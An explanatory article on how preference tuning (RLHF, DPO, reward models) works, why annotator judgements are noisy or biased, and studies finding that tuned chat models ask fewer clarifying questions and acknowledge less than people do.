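# Where preference tuning falls short of conversational norms and of what users want

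## How preference tuning works and what conversation requires

Preference tuning is any training of a language model on judgements of which reply is better. It comes late in building a chat assistant, after the model has learned to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. A model with only that earlier training tends to continue a question instead of answering it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, Lambert (2026) gives the raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with executive orders, part of a search query and the day of the week on which 2009 began. Tülu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same raw model, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

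Some of that change comes from imitating example answers. Preference tuning works on tone, length, layout and manner, which imitation handles less well. Nobody can write down a rule for the right answer in these areas, but most people can say which of two answers they like better. The best-known form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which ChatGPT made famous in 2022.

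Linguists and psychologists had learned a good deal about what makes a conversation succeed long before preference tuning existed. It is not obvious that preference tuning can teach a model those things when the training signal is only that one reply is better than another.

### From a comparison to a tuned assistant

Most later preference-tuning recipes derive from the one OpenAI described in 2022 for its InstructGPT model. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good replies to sample prompts and the model learns to reproduce them word by word. InstructGPT used only about 10,000 such examples. They teach the model the question-and-answer format and make its replies good enough to be worth comparing in the later steps.

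Next the developer collects comparisons. The current model, or a closely related one, produces two or more replies to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the one they prefer. Anthropic's early interface offered eight grades, from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other, but Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the reward model learned only which reply was preferred. The chosen reply may be incorrect or even bad, as long as the annotator judged it better than the alternatives.

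The assistant will go on to produce millions of replies that no annotator has seen, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a reply into one number. The link between numbers and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

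P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. The prediction depends only on the gap between them, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. A gap of 0 predicts an even split. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), so the higher-scored reply should win 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If A scores one point higher than B and the annotator chose A, the correction is small, proportional to the remaining 27%, and widens the gap. If the annotator chose B, the correction is proportional to 73% and narrows the gap.

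Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, which seems fair, but it doesn't represent the reason behind a choice. It also treats a pair of replies that everyone finds hard to choose between the same as a pair on which annotators firmly disagree, so it pools people who want different things.

The last step is optimisation. The assistant writes replies to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. (A cheaper use of the same scores is best-of-N: draw N replies and keep the top scorer.) The score is only a stand-in for what people like, and an optimiser that pushes hard enough will find replies where the two part company, which is over-optimisation. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the reference model, the model as it stood before preference tuning:

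maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this expression, x is a prompt, y a reply, π the assistant in training and π_ref the reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assistant's distribution of replies has moved from the reference model's. The developer sets β, and the larger it is, the more training favors staying close to the reference model over raising the score.

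This objective has an exact solution. The ideal tuned model multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose only two replies are possible, both equally likely at the start, and 60% of comparisons favour the first. A reward model that fits those choices perfectly will put the scores 0.41 apart. With β at 1, the tuned model gives the first reply 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, it gives the first reply 98% of the time, so the reply that 40% of comparisons favoured nearly disappears even though the tuning has worked as designed. Real training runs stop short of the ideal, so this calculation shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

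Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, reaches the same goal by running that solution backwards, deriving the scores from the ideal model. A reply's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the tuned model's probability of giving that reply and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is infeasible to compute, since it involves a sum over every possible reply, but it cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The developer can then drop the separate reward model and adjust the assistant itself until its own probabilities, measured against the reference model's, predict the annotators' choices. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, with the largest adjustments for pairs that the assistant still ranks the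 wrong way round.

DPO is simpler and needs less compute, and much of the open work on assistants through 2024 used it. One known oddity is that the probability of both replies can fall during training, with the rejected one's falling faster, because the loss rewards only a wider gap between them. Some probability may then drift to replies nobody has judged. Lambert mentions this as a possible reason why methods that generate and score fresh replies can do better, but holds that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data.

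### How much of the signal still comes from people

Human comparisons were central to the training recipe in 2022 but are now one part among several. The exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, according to Lambert, and the developers of the most complex models do not publish their full recipes.

Price explains part of the change. Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs about a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes over ten, while a judgement from a strong language model costs less than a cent. In AI feedback, such a model replaces the human annotator, sometimes applying written principles, as in Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic uses for Claude. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but fairly unbiased, while AI labels are consistent but systematically biased. Some preference data now involve hardly any judging.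 The makers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, took "chosen" replies from a large Qwen model and "rejected" ones from a tiny Qwen model, so the labels depend on the size of the model rather than on an assessment of the text.

Verifiable rewards don't use preferences. Instead, a program checks whether the answer to a maths problem is right, or whether code passes its tests. Rubrics fall between verifiable rewards and preferences. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, which a language model applies to each reply. Lambert reproduces an example about a museum exhibit, in which some criteria are close to checkable (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture) and others are as subjective as any preference (language that stimulates curiosity). Rubrics appeal partly because a grader can see why a reply scored well, whereas *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement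 Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes RLHF's single score as opaque and hard to interpret. *JudgmentBench* (2026) calls rubrics and preferences the two dominant forms of supervision where rewards are not verifiable. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded tasks as a standard stage of training, and its own runs omit the KL penalty.

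NVIDIA's reports on its open Nemotron models describe one current training mixture in some detail. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained its reward model on synthetic safety data, human-annotated comparisons from HelpSteer3, and votes from Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the primary stage of reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards. A separate RLHF stage follows, which is meant to improve instruction-following, robustness and the overall quality of interaction.

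*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a newer method, used for the Super model. NVIDIA first trained with verifiable rewards and RLHF together, then trained several specialist teacher models and had one student learn from all of them, each on its own kind of prompt. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar merger of more than ten specialists. One Nemotron teacher handled chat and human preferences and was trained mainly with RLHF, partly on newly collected preference data. It covered 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second, which aimed at chat quality and vision. Based on the batch sizes, that is roughly 15,000 of the 56,000 prompts across both rounds.

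Even this RLHF differs from the 2022 version. The reward model is a language model that reasons before it scores. It compares every reply with a fixed one from Google's Gemma 4, and the final reward is an average over several rubrics. Human choices therefore still shape how the model converses, but only through one or two intermediate steps. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not made public whether they keep a similar proportion.

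### What conversation requires

A user types, "my bread dough isn't rising and I've got people coming at seven". The assistant asks, "Is it warm where the dough is?" The user answers, "the heating's broken". The assistant replies, "That'll be it, then. Cold slows yeast down. Put the bowl in the oven with only the light on and give it an hour." The user objects, "no, it's in the tin already, I shaped it". The assistant says, "Ah, already shaped. Then put the tin in there instead, and take it out while the oven heats up."

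This simple exchange depends on at least four skills. The first is keeping track of common ground, which is what the participants mutually take to be known and agreed. Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer, in *Contributing to Discourse* (1989), argued that saying something does not by itself add to common ground. The other person has to give some evidence of having understood it, until both believe that the understanding is good enough for current purposes. The evidence can be as slight as continued attention or a relevant next remark, or as strong as repeating the words back. Utterances that build or check common ground are called grounding acts. Examples in this exchange are the question about warmth, "That'll be it, then" and "Ah, already shaped". People in a text chat can't nod, so they have to do more of their grounding in words.

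The qualification "for current purposes" matters because checking takes time and some mistakes are worse than others. A wrong guess about a child's dose of medicine could do far more harm than a wrong guess about dough, which ruins a loaf. It is also a fault to ask a clarifying question when the conversation has already made the answer plain.

The user never says that the kitchen is cold, and "The heating's broken" conveys it only because the assistant takes the remark as an answer to its question. Paul Grice, a philosopher of language, explained this in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). People generally assume that a speaker is cooperating, which Grice spelled out in four maxims. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the exchange needs and no more; quality is not to say what you believe is false or lack evidence for; relation is to be relevant; and manner is to be clear,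 brief and orderly. When a remark seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for a further meaning that would satisfy it, called an implicature. By mentioning guests at seven, the user also implies that they want bread tonight, so a sound essay on the biology of yeast would satisfy quality but fail on quantity and relation.

The assistant then wrongly assumes there is a bowl, the instruction reveals the assumption, and the user corrects it. Conversation analysts call this repair. In 1977, Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks described how repair is organised and found that people strongly prefer to let speakers fix problems in their own talk. A listener who notices a problem will often only flag it ("which one?") and leave the correction to the speaker. Repair also requires the other party to act on the correction. Here the assistant changes the plan so that it no longer needs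 a bowl, whereas a worse assistant might apologise at length and repeat the same advice.

Fitting tone and detail to the listener is the least codified of the four. The assistant says "give it an hour" to a hurried amateur, but a professional baker might want dough temperatures and would understand the word "proving". Tone can also vary while the advice stays much the same. Lambert invents two replies to someone panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One tells the person to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other says the panic is normal, then suggests a single run-through and some rest. Many people would choose the second, but someone who finds sympathy irritating would not, and the one-line prompt doesn't show which kind of person wrote it.

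What grounding and the maxims require depends on the purpose of a conversation, so they can apply to an assistant even though Clark, Grice and Schegloff studied people talking to people. One could reasonably object that a user who types four words into a chat box may want a search engine and not a partner. But if the purpose is a quick fact, a bare answer with no question or acknowledgement is enough to meet these norms. The assistant has to tell which of the two the user wants.

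### Three meanings of "what users want"

Suppose the assistant had offered the user with the dough two replies to that first message: the short question about warmth, and a page with headings on seven reasons why bread fails to rise. The user might well pick the page, because it looks thorough and demands no answer. The reply chosen on the spot is what the user wants in the first sense. By the next morning, after reading through six causes that did not apply, the same user may think the question would have been better. The reply endorsed on reflection is what the user wants in the second sense. The third sense is the reply that in fact serves the user's purpose, which here is to have bread at seven. Users can be wrong about this even on reflection. For example, the fourth item on the page might have held the cure, but the user stopped reading before reaching it.

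The three senses often coincide, and then a comparison works as well as any other measure. Economists have long known that they can differ. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert cites Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that choice is not the same as preference, and Albert Hirschman's 1984 argument that people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, a person can pick the cake and wish to be someone who doesn't. These arguments separate the first sense from the second. You don't need a theory of preference to assess the third, but someone has to check the bread.

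Each sense calls for different evidence, and some kinds take more effort to collect. A choice on the spot takes one click. A considered judgement requires going back to the person after the advice has had time to work or fail, and a record of outcomes requires tracking what happens to the person after the conversation. The standard pipeline uses the click. According to Lambert, the clicks for the most popular assistants usually come from a professional workforce. These annotators are therefore judging advice about problems they don't have themselves.

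## What an annotator's comparison measures

Suppose a developer puts the message about the bread dough into an annotation task. The annotator sees it with two replies side by side, the short question about warmth and the page of seven reasons, and has to click on the better one. The choice depends not only on the replies but also on the instructions, the screen and the time available.

### From reading to clicking

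In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told annotators to read a prompt and two replies, imagine they had sent the prompt themselves, and rate from 1 to 5 how happy they would be with each reply, using whatever criteria they thought important. Annotators earned £0.30 per pair and a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than about 83 seconds, even though some prompts contained a whole news article. In that time, an annotator can form an impression of a reply but can't check many of its facts.

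The wording of the instructions also affects annotators' judgments. Hosking and colleagues had a second group look for specific errors before giving an overall score, and that group's scores tracked almost every type of error more closely. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that changing only the question can shift people's stated preferences, by an amount that varies with the task. It is unclear how far this applies to chat. Lambert calls the design of these interfaces "more of an art than a science", because few people have studied how small changes to the screen affect behaviour.

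Many interfaces also force annotators to choose one reply, so a tie is recorded as a preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared replies to questions they had asked ChatGPT, and could say that one reply was much better or slightly better, or that the two were about the same. They chose "about the same" in 148 of 821 judgements (18%), even though the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially.

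### What one label leaves out

A typical preference dataset records the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply, but not the annotator's reason or hesitation. When several people judge the same pair, developers commonly keep only the majority's choice. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the public release of HelpSteer2, a set of rated replies from NVIDIA, left out samples with high disagreement altogether.

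A single label also cannot show whether the same person would make the same choice again. Ten of the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* returned after three days and judged 75 pairs a second time, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% where they had first called it much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. They were judging answers to their own questions, so one might expect steadier choices from them than from annotators judging answers to other people's questions. But ten people is a very small sample, and some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other reply.

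Two different patterns of preference could produce that 68% self-agreement. People may have a mild preference on every pair and click on their usual favourite with probability p. Their choices in two sessions then match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. Or they may have a firm view on 36% of pairs and click at random on the other 64%. They would then match themselves on all of the first group and half of the second, which also gives 68%. Collecting more labels would uncover a real preference on every pair in the first case, but in the second case most pairs have no preference to uncover.

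Asking annotators for their reasons may not help much. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people each chose between replies in 20 pairs and then justified some of their choices. Four times per person, the justification page presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. In 91% of these 200 swaps, the annotator raised no objection. One person chose a reply that used the planet Venus to explain Lucifer's title "morning star", then praised the other reply, which calls Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate. The experiment suggests that people have a poor understanding of why they chose, though some may have noticed the swaps and kept quiet, since 40% showed some awareness of them. It does not show that the labels were wrong, because the annotators made their choices before the swaps.

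Unstable labels can damage a reward model without much reducing its accuracy, which is what developers usually check. Wu flipped some of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, and trained reward models on the altered data. Flipping 10% at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Yet flipping about 16% halved the average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected replies, while a larger model took 33%. The choice of pairs mattered even more. Flipping the 30% with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. That is worrying because people in the retest were also least consistent on close calls.

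### Four kinds of response

Survey researchers met this problem long before AI developers did. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave essentially unrelated answers. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to annotation and distinguishes four kinds of response.

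A non-attitude is an answer with no preference behind it. In the PRISM dataset, people talk with language models and score the replies. One annotator rated the same exchange three times, in which a user says "Hello" and the model replies with a friendly offer of help. The scores were 10, 50 and 100, and it is hard to think of a preference that would explain all three.

A constructed preference is one the annotator assembles on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Another PRISM annotator rated the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model once at 87 and once at 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the annotator may have noticed a different quality each time. An annotator comparing the two bread replies could likewise think first of thoroughness one day and of the guests at seven on another.

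Measurement artefacts come from the task or from how someone carries it out. One annotator gave 91 to a reply that only repeated the user's message, and 50 to the identical reply another time. Vague criteria cause a similar problem, because "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Given the two replies to the person panicking about a presentation, the first annotator might choose the plain list of advice and the second the sympathetic version, even if they disagree only about what "helpful" means.

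A genuine preference holds up over time and across rewordings, and it predicts the person's other choices. Someone who dislikes bulleted lists and always picks the paragraph has a genuine preference. Genuine preferences can also be unsettled. Ghafouri and colleagues place in this category an annotator who scored the same reply 63 and 85. The reply agreed that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

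One proposal is to drop or down-weight non-attitudes, elicit constructed preferences more carefully, repair tasks that produce artefacts, and train on genuine preferences even where they conflict. But sorting real labels this way is difficult. A retest may show that an answer is unstable, but deciding whether the annotator had no view or several competing ones requires a judgement about the content. Retests also won't detect the problem when an annotator always reads "helpful" as "informative".

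In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators were consistent with themselves but not with each other. They rated the similarity of two replies on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again, in reverse order and after a long delay, nobody's rating moved by more than one point. But agreement between annotators about similarity of meaning was only 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These ratings didn't measure preference, but the same pattern in preference data would look like a difference in taste even if a vague question caused it.

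### How inconsistent the ratings are

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if the same person rated two closely similar items at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 20% of the PRISM pairs (136 of 683) and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs (240 of 673) were inconsistent. The PRISM figure is uncertain because an appendix gives 55% at what appears to be the same similarity threshold.

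The cleanest PRISM evidence comes from 44 cases in which one person gave the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They selected the cases for being inconsistent, so these proportions can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are in general. The coding also relied heavily on subject matter. The coders classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes, largely because they could not imagine a preference about them.

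PluriHarms examined whether wording alone could change a rating. It used three pairs of prompts that a researcher judged to make the same request in different words. In 17% of the 281 responses to these pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a close paraphrase.

The headline result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. Both figures may overstate the effect of filtering. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators, who rated prompts as more harmful, and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by about 6.6 points. The 18.6% comes from a simulation that drew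 five annotators at a time. In its detailed results, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when only consistent annotators voted and for 11 when only inconsistent ones did. If there were 150 prompts, the 18.6% is roughly those two counts combined, and filtering out inconsistent annotators flips about 11%.

This part of the analysis defines inconsistency as the variance of one person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, divided by the variance expected from random sets of that person's ratings. But a theme can include both mild and severe prompts, and an annotator who carefully tells them apart will have a higher ratio than one who calls them all harmful. The strong correlation between a high ratio and lenient ratings (−0.65) may therefore partly reflect finer distinctions, not only unstable opinions.

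Harm ratings also differ from comparisons of conversational style. A person who wavers over reactor prompts may still consistently prefer a friendly reply to a curt one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences where one reply is clearly better, and they leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model. Widely used preference datasets rarely have the same person judge the same reply twice, so nobody knows how common non-attitudes are in ordinary chat comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items to find out would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation project.

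### Why annotators disagree

Even annotators with settled preferences often disagree. Zhang and colleagues recovered the individual judgements behind the datasets MultiPref (four annotators for each of 10,000 pairs) and HelpSteer2 (three to five for each of 12,000). Leaving aside pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, annotators disagreed about the better reply in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why. A dispute may have several causes, so the percentages below can overlap.

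| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one sensible reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |

Annotator carelessness explains few of these disputes. When asked whether gold or silver makes the better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and either reply could suit some users. Several of the causes concern how well a reply fits the user, which annotators can only guess when they don't know the user. Reward models trained in the usual way do not distinguish pairs of replies that annotators disagree about from pairs they agree on. Zhang and colleagues tried to tell the two kinds of pair apart by the size of the gap between the replies' reward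 scores, and did slightly worse than chance.

Experts also disagree. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71% of the time, and all three agreed on 58% of pairs, compared with the 50% and 25% expected from random choices. They agreed most on law and least on the arts and daily life. Agreement can be lower for short chat replies, as in Wu's experiment, where annotators matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time.

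### Errors that averaging leaves in

Pooling many judgements reduces random error. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people react to advertising in chatbot replies, repeatedly split its annotations into random halves and compared the preferences each half implied. Reliability was about 0.97, close to the maximum of 1. A developer can therefore get a stable answer about which reply most annotators like, but that answer will still be wrong about quality if the annotators share a mistake.

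Hosking and colleagues documented one such mistake early on, with models that are now long out of date. One group of annotators gave replies an overall score, while another checked the same replies for ten kinds of error, including repetition, irrelevance and false statements. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and by much more than factual errors or misstatements of what the prompt had said.

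One reason is that annotators missed errors. In a follow-up, the researchers prompted models to write in either a cautious or an authoritative tone, then checked a sample of the replies themselves. They found factual errors in 25% of the authoritative replies, while annotators had reported them in 2%. In the cautious replies, the researchers found errors in 12.5% and annotators in 7%. Annotators had been instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their own ratings are not neutral, but the difference is large. Because annotators also disliked hedged language, a confident reply benefits both from its tone and from having its mistakes overlooked.

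Annotators' working conditions might also cause shared errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that annotators under prolonged strain come to favour replies that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation and delay practical advice. This would differ from a preference for agreement, since a reply can validate a user's feelings without endorsing any of their beliefs. If many annotators work for the same contractor, with the same quotas and distressing material, their preferences could shift in the same direction.

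Even a small drift could matter. Suppose strain affects 20% of judgements and makes annotators 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating reply in those cases. An even split then becomes 53 to 47 in favour of that reply, and collecting more labels doesn't correct it. A reward model that fits this split exactly will score the validating reply 0.12 higher. If the two replies started out equally likely and β is 0.1, a model tuned to the optimum would give the validating reply 77% of the time.

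Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the 20% and the 15 points for illustration and report no measurements. Their evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, where people review violent and abusive material, and they acknowledge that little is known about people who compare chat replies. They make five predictions and plan a pilot study on three successive versions of Tülu 3. The pilot would test whether their measures of emotional style work, but it could not show that annotators' strain caused any difference it found. Showing that would require controlled experiments or records of what each annotator had seen and when, and the companies do not publish such records.

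## Fewer clarifying questions and acknowledgements after preference tuning

If annotators tend to choose a long answer over a short clarifying question, an assistant tuned on their choices should ask fewer questions. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) looked for this effect by counting grounding acts, such as clarifying questions and acknowledgements, first in finished chat models and then at successive points in training.

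### A model in the expert's place

The study counted three kinds of act. A clarification checks what the other person meant. A follow-up asks for more detail about something the speaker has already understood, such as "Are you happy about the new position?" An acknowledgement shows understanding, and a message counted as one only if it did nothing else, as in "Ah, I see." A sentence of sympathy followed by a paragraph of advice therefore did not count.

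The conversations came from three collections of online chats in English. In the first, crowd workers with some training gave emotional support. In the second, teachers tutored learners of English, and in the third, crowd workers tried to persuade others to give to charity. The researchers took 100 conversations from each collection. For each turn by the helper, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, the real conversation up to that point and a short instruction, such as to play a therapist, and had it write its own version of the turn. They never added these versions to the conversation, so the model and the person always responded to the same history. GPT-4 labelled the acts in both versions, and its labels closely matched the researchers' own on a test sample.

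In one emotional-support chat, a person wrote that they had no close friends because they didn't trust people. The human helper asked whether they meant family or people in general. GPT-3.5 expressed understanding and advised the person to take their time, since trust has to be mutual.

The table gives the percentage of turns that contained each act, for people and then for GPT-3.5.

| Conversations | Follow-ups | Acknowledgements | Clarifications |
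| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional support | 27.9 / 10.8 | 12.9 / 1.1 | 3.1 / 0.0 |
| Teaching | 12.0 / 11.6 | 16.6 / 5.7 | 3.8 / 0.6 |
| Persuasion | 8.2 / 1.7 | 6.1 / 1.8 | 0.3 / 0.0 |

Shaikh and colleagues report that the model's replies were on average 77.5% less likely than human turns to contain a grounding act. That figure averages the separate reductions for the three acts, so rare clarifications count as much as common follow-ups. Counting the acts together gives reductions that are still large but smaller in all three collections: 73% in emotional support, 76% in persuasion and 45% in teaching, where GPT-3.5 asked almost as many follow-ups as the teachers did.

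Frequency alone would be a poor test, since a model could pass it by ending a fixed share of its messages with a question. The second measure was therefore agreement with people about where the acts belong. It uses Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for comparing two raters:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of turns on which the person and the model match (both ask, or neither does), and p_e is the share on which they would match by chance, given how often each asks. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

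In the emotional-support chats, human helpers asked follow-up questions on 28% of turns and GPT-3.5 on 11%. At those rates, they would match on 67% of turns by chance, mostly because neither asked. The measured kappa was 0.12, which implies a match on about 71%. At that level of agreement, roughly 47% of the model's follow-ups fell where the helper had also asked one, compared with 28% expected by chance.

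People don't agree perfectly with each other either. Shaikh and colleagues recruited therapists and counsellors online and had two of them continue each of 50 emotional-support chats. Their kappa was 0.36 for follow-ups, 0.29 for acknowledgements and 0.48 for clarifications, though the last figure is based on only four clarifications. GPT-3.5's kappas were well below these, partly because it asked so few questions. Even if all its follow-ups had come where the helper asked one, its kappa for follow-ups could have been at most 0.48.

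### What changed during training

These counts cannot show which stage of training was responsible. GPT-3.5 Instruct, an older-style OpenAI model, asked follow-up questions on 29% of turns, about as often as people, while GPT-4 asked them on 12%. But OpenAI had not published enough about either model to explain the difference.

Shaikh and colleagues therefore trained their own model. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on example conversations from the UltraChat dataset, then applied DPO with UltraFeedback, a large set of preference pairs. They saved ten copies of the model during each stage and ran the emotional-support test on every copy. Agreement with people showed no trend during supervised fine-tuning but declined during DPO. The correlation between the amount of DPO training and kappa was −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifications, where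 −1 would be a perfectly steady fall.

Those correlations describe how consistent the decline was, not how large. Between the supervised model and the DPO model, kappa fell from 0.18 to 0.15 for follow-ups, from 0.27 to 0.19 for acknowledgements and from 0.12 to 0.10 for clarifications. The margins of error overlap in all three cases. This was also a single run. DPO started from the supervised copy with the highest agreement, whose score may have been partly luck. But luck would explain an early drop better than a continuing one, so the trend is still some evidence of a real decline.

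Grounding acts became slightly more common overall in the DPO model, which does not fit easily with the idea that preference tuning makes them rarer. Follow-ups, which ask for elaboration, fell from 20% of turns to 16%, but acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%, well past the human rate of 13%, and clarifications rose from 0.5% to 0.9%. The timing of the model's grounding acts, however, matched that of the human helpers less well.

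UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI judge, so we can learn little about human annotators from the Mistral run. Shaikh and colleagues also tested versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had tuned on three human-feedback datasets. Some were tuned with DPO and others with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used in early RLHF. The table shows the percentage of emotional-support turns with each act, with kappa in brackets.

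| Model | Follow-ups | Acknowledgements | Clarifications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human helpers | 27.9 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| Llama 7B before any tuning | 15.6 (0.18) | 15.3 (0.23) | 3.0 (0.14) |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 15.2 (0.19) | 16.7 (0.29) | 2.2 (0.14) |
| After fine-tuning and DPO | 11.2 (0.12) | 16.1 (0.18) | 2.1 (0.05) |
| After fine-tuning and PPO | 12.1 (0.13) | 14.1 (0.20) | 2.6 (0.07) |

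Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, PPO lowered the frequency of grounding acts by an average of 7% and DPO by 12%. Agreement on where to place these acts, measured by kappa, fell by around 40% under both algorithms. It fell for all three acts in both cases, so worse placement is the paper's best-supported finding.

The evidence on frequency is weaker. Clarifications became more common after PPO, and acknowledgements were above the human rate at every stage. The decline is clearest for follow-ups, but even before any tuning, the model asked them about 12 percentage points less often than people did. DPO widened the gap by another 4 points, so preference tuning accounts for about a quarter of the final gap in this model. The rest presumably comes from its pretraining text or from the artificial task of playing a therapist.

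### Questions in the preference data

The UltraFeedback preference dataset leans mildly against replies that contain questions, and optimisation can greatly amplify a mild lean. Shaikh and colleagues found at least one question in 13.77% of preferred replies and 18.35% of rejected ones, so when only one reply in a pair contained a question, that reply lost at least 57% of the time.

The count doesn't establish why those replies lost. It includes rhetorical questions, questions inside a story and offers to continue, along with real requests for information. Weak replies may also contain more questions but lose for other reasons. Because an AI judge supplied the labels, the count can't show that people dislike being asked questions. The same count would have been more informative on the human datasets behind the Llama models, but nobody ran it. Human annotators could plausibly also favor replies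 with fewer questions, because they judge a question without seeing what the answer would have made possible.

Shaikh and colleagues also tried prompting for the missing behaviour, instructing GPT-3.5 to clarify, follow up and acknowledge like a trained therapist, without overdoing it. Follow-ups rose from 11% of turns to 42%, about 1.5 times the human helpers' rate. Clarifications rose only from none to about 1%, and agreement with the human helpers on when to clarify was slightly below chance (kappa just under zero). Agreement on acknowledgements barely changed.

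Shaikh and colleagues conclude that prompting brings minimal gains in agreement. That seems too harsh for follow-up questions, where prompting raised GPT-3.5's kappa from 0.12 to 0.26, the highest of any model they tested on follow-ups. By the same calculation as before, the prompted model asked a follow-up at about 64% of the points where the helper had asked one, up from 18%, but more than half of its follow-ups came where the helper had not asked any. GPT-3.5 could evidently produce the questions, but even with an instruction it only roughly matched when they were wanted.

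### Logs of real use

These experiments used staged chats in which the model played a part. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) instead labelled about 55,000 logged conversations from WildChat, whose users received free access to OpenAI models in return for their data, and 13,000 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. They compared these with 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant.

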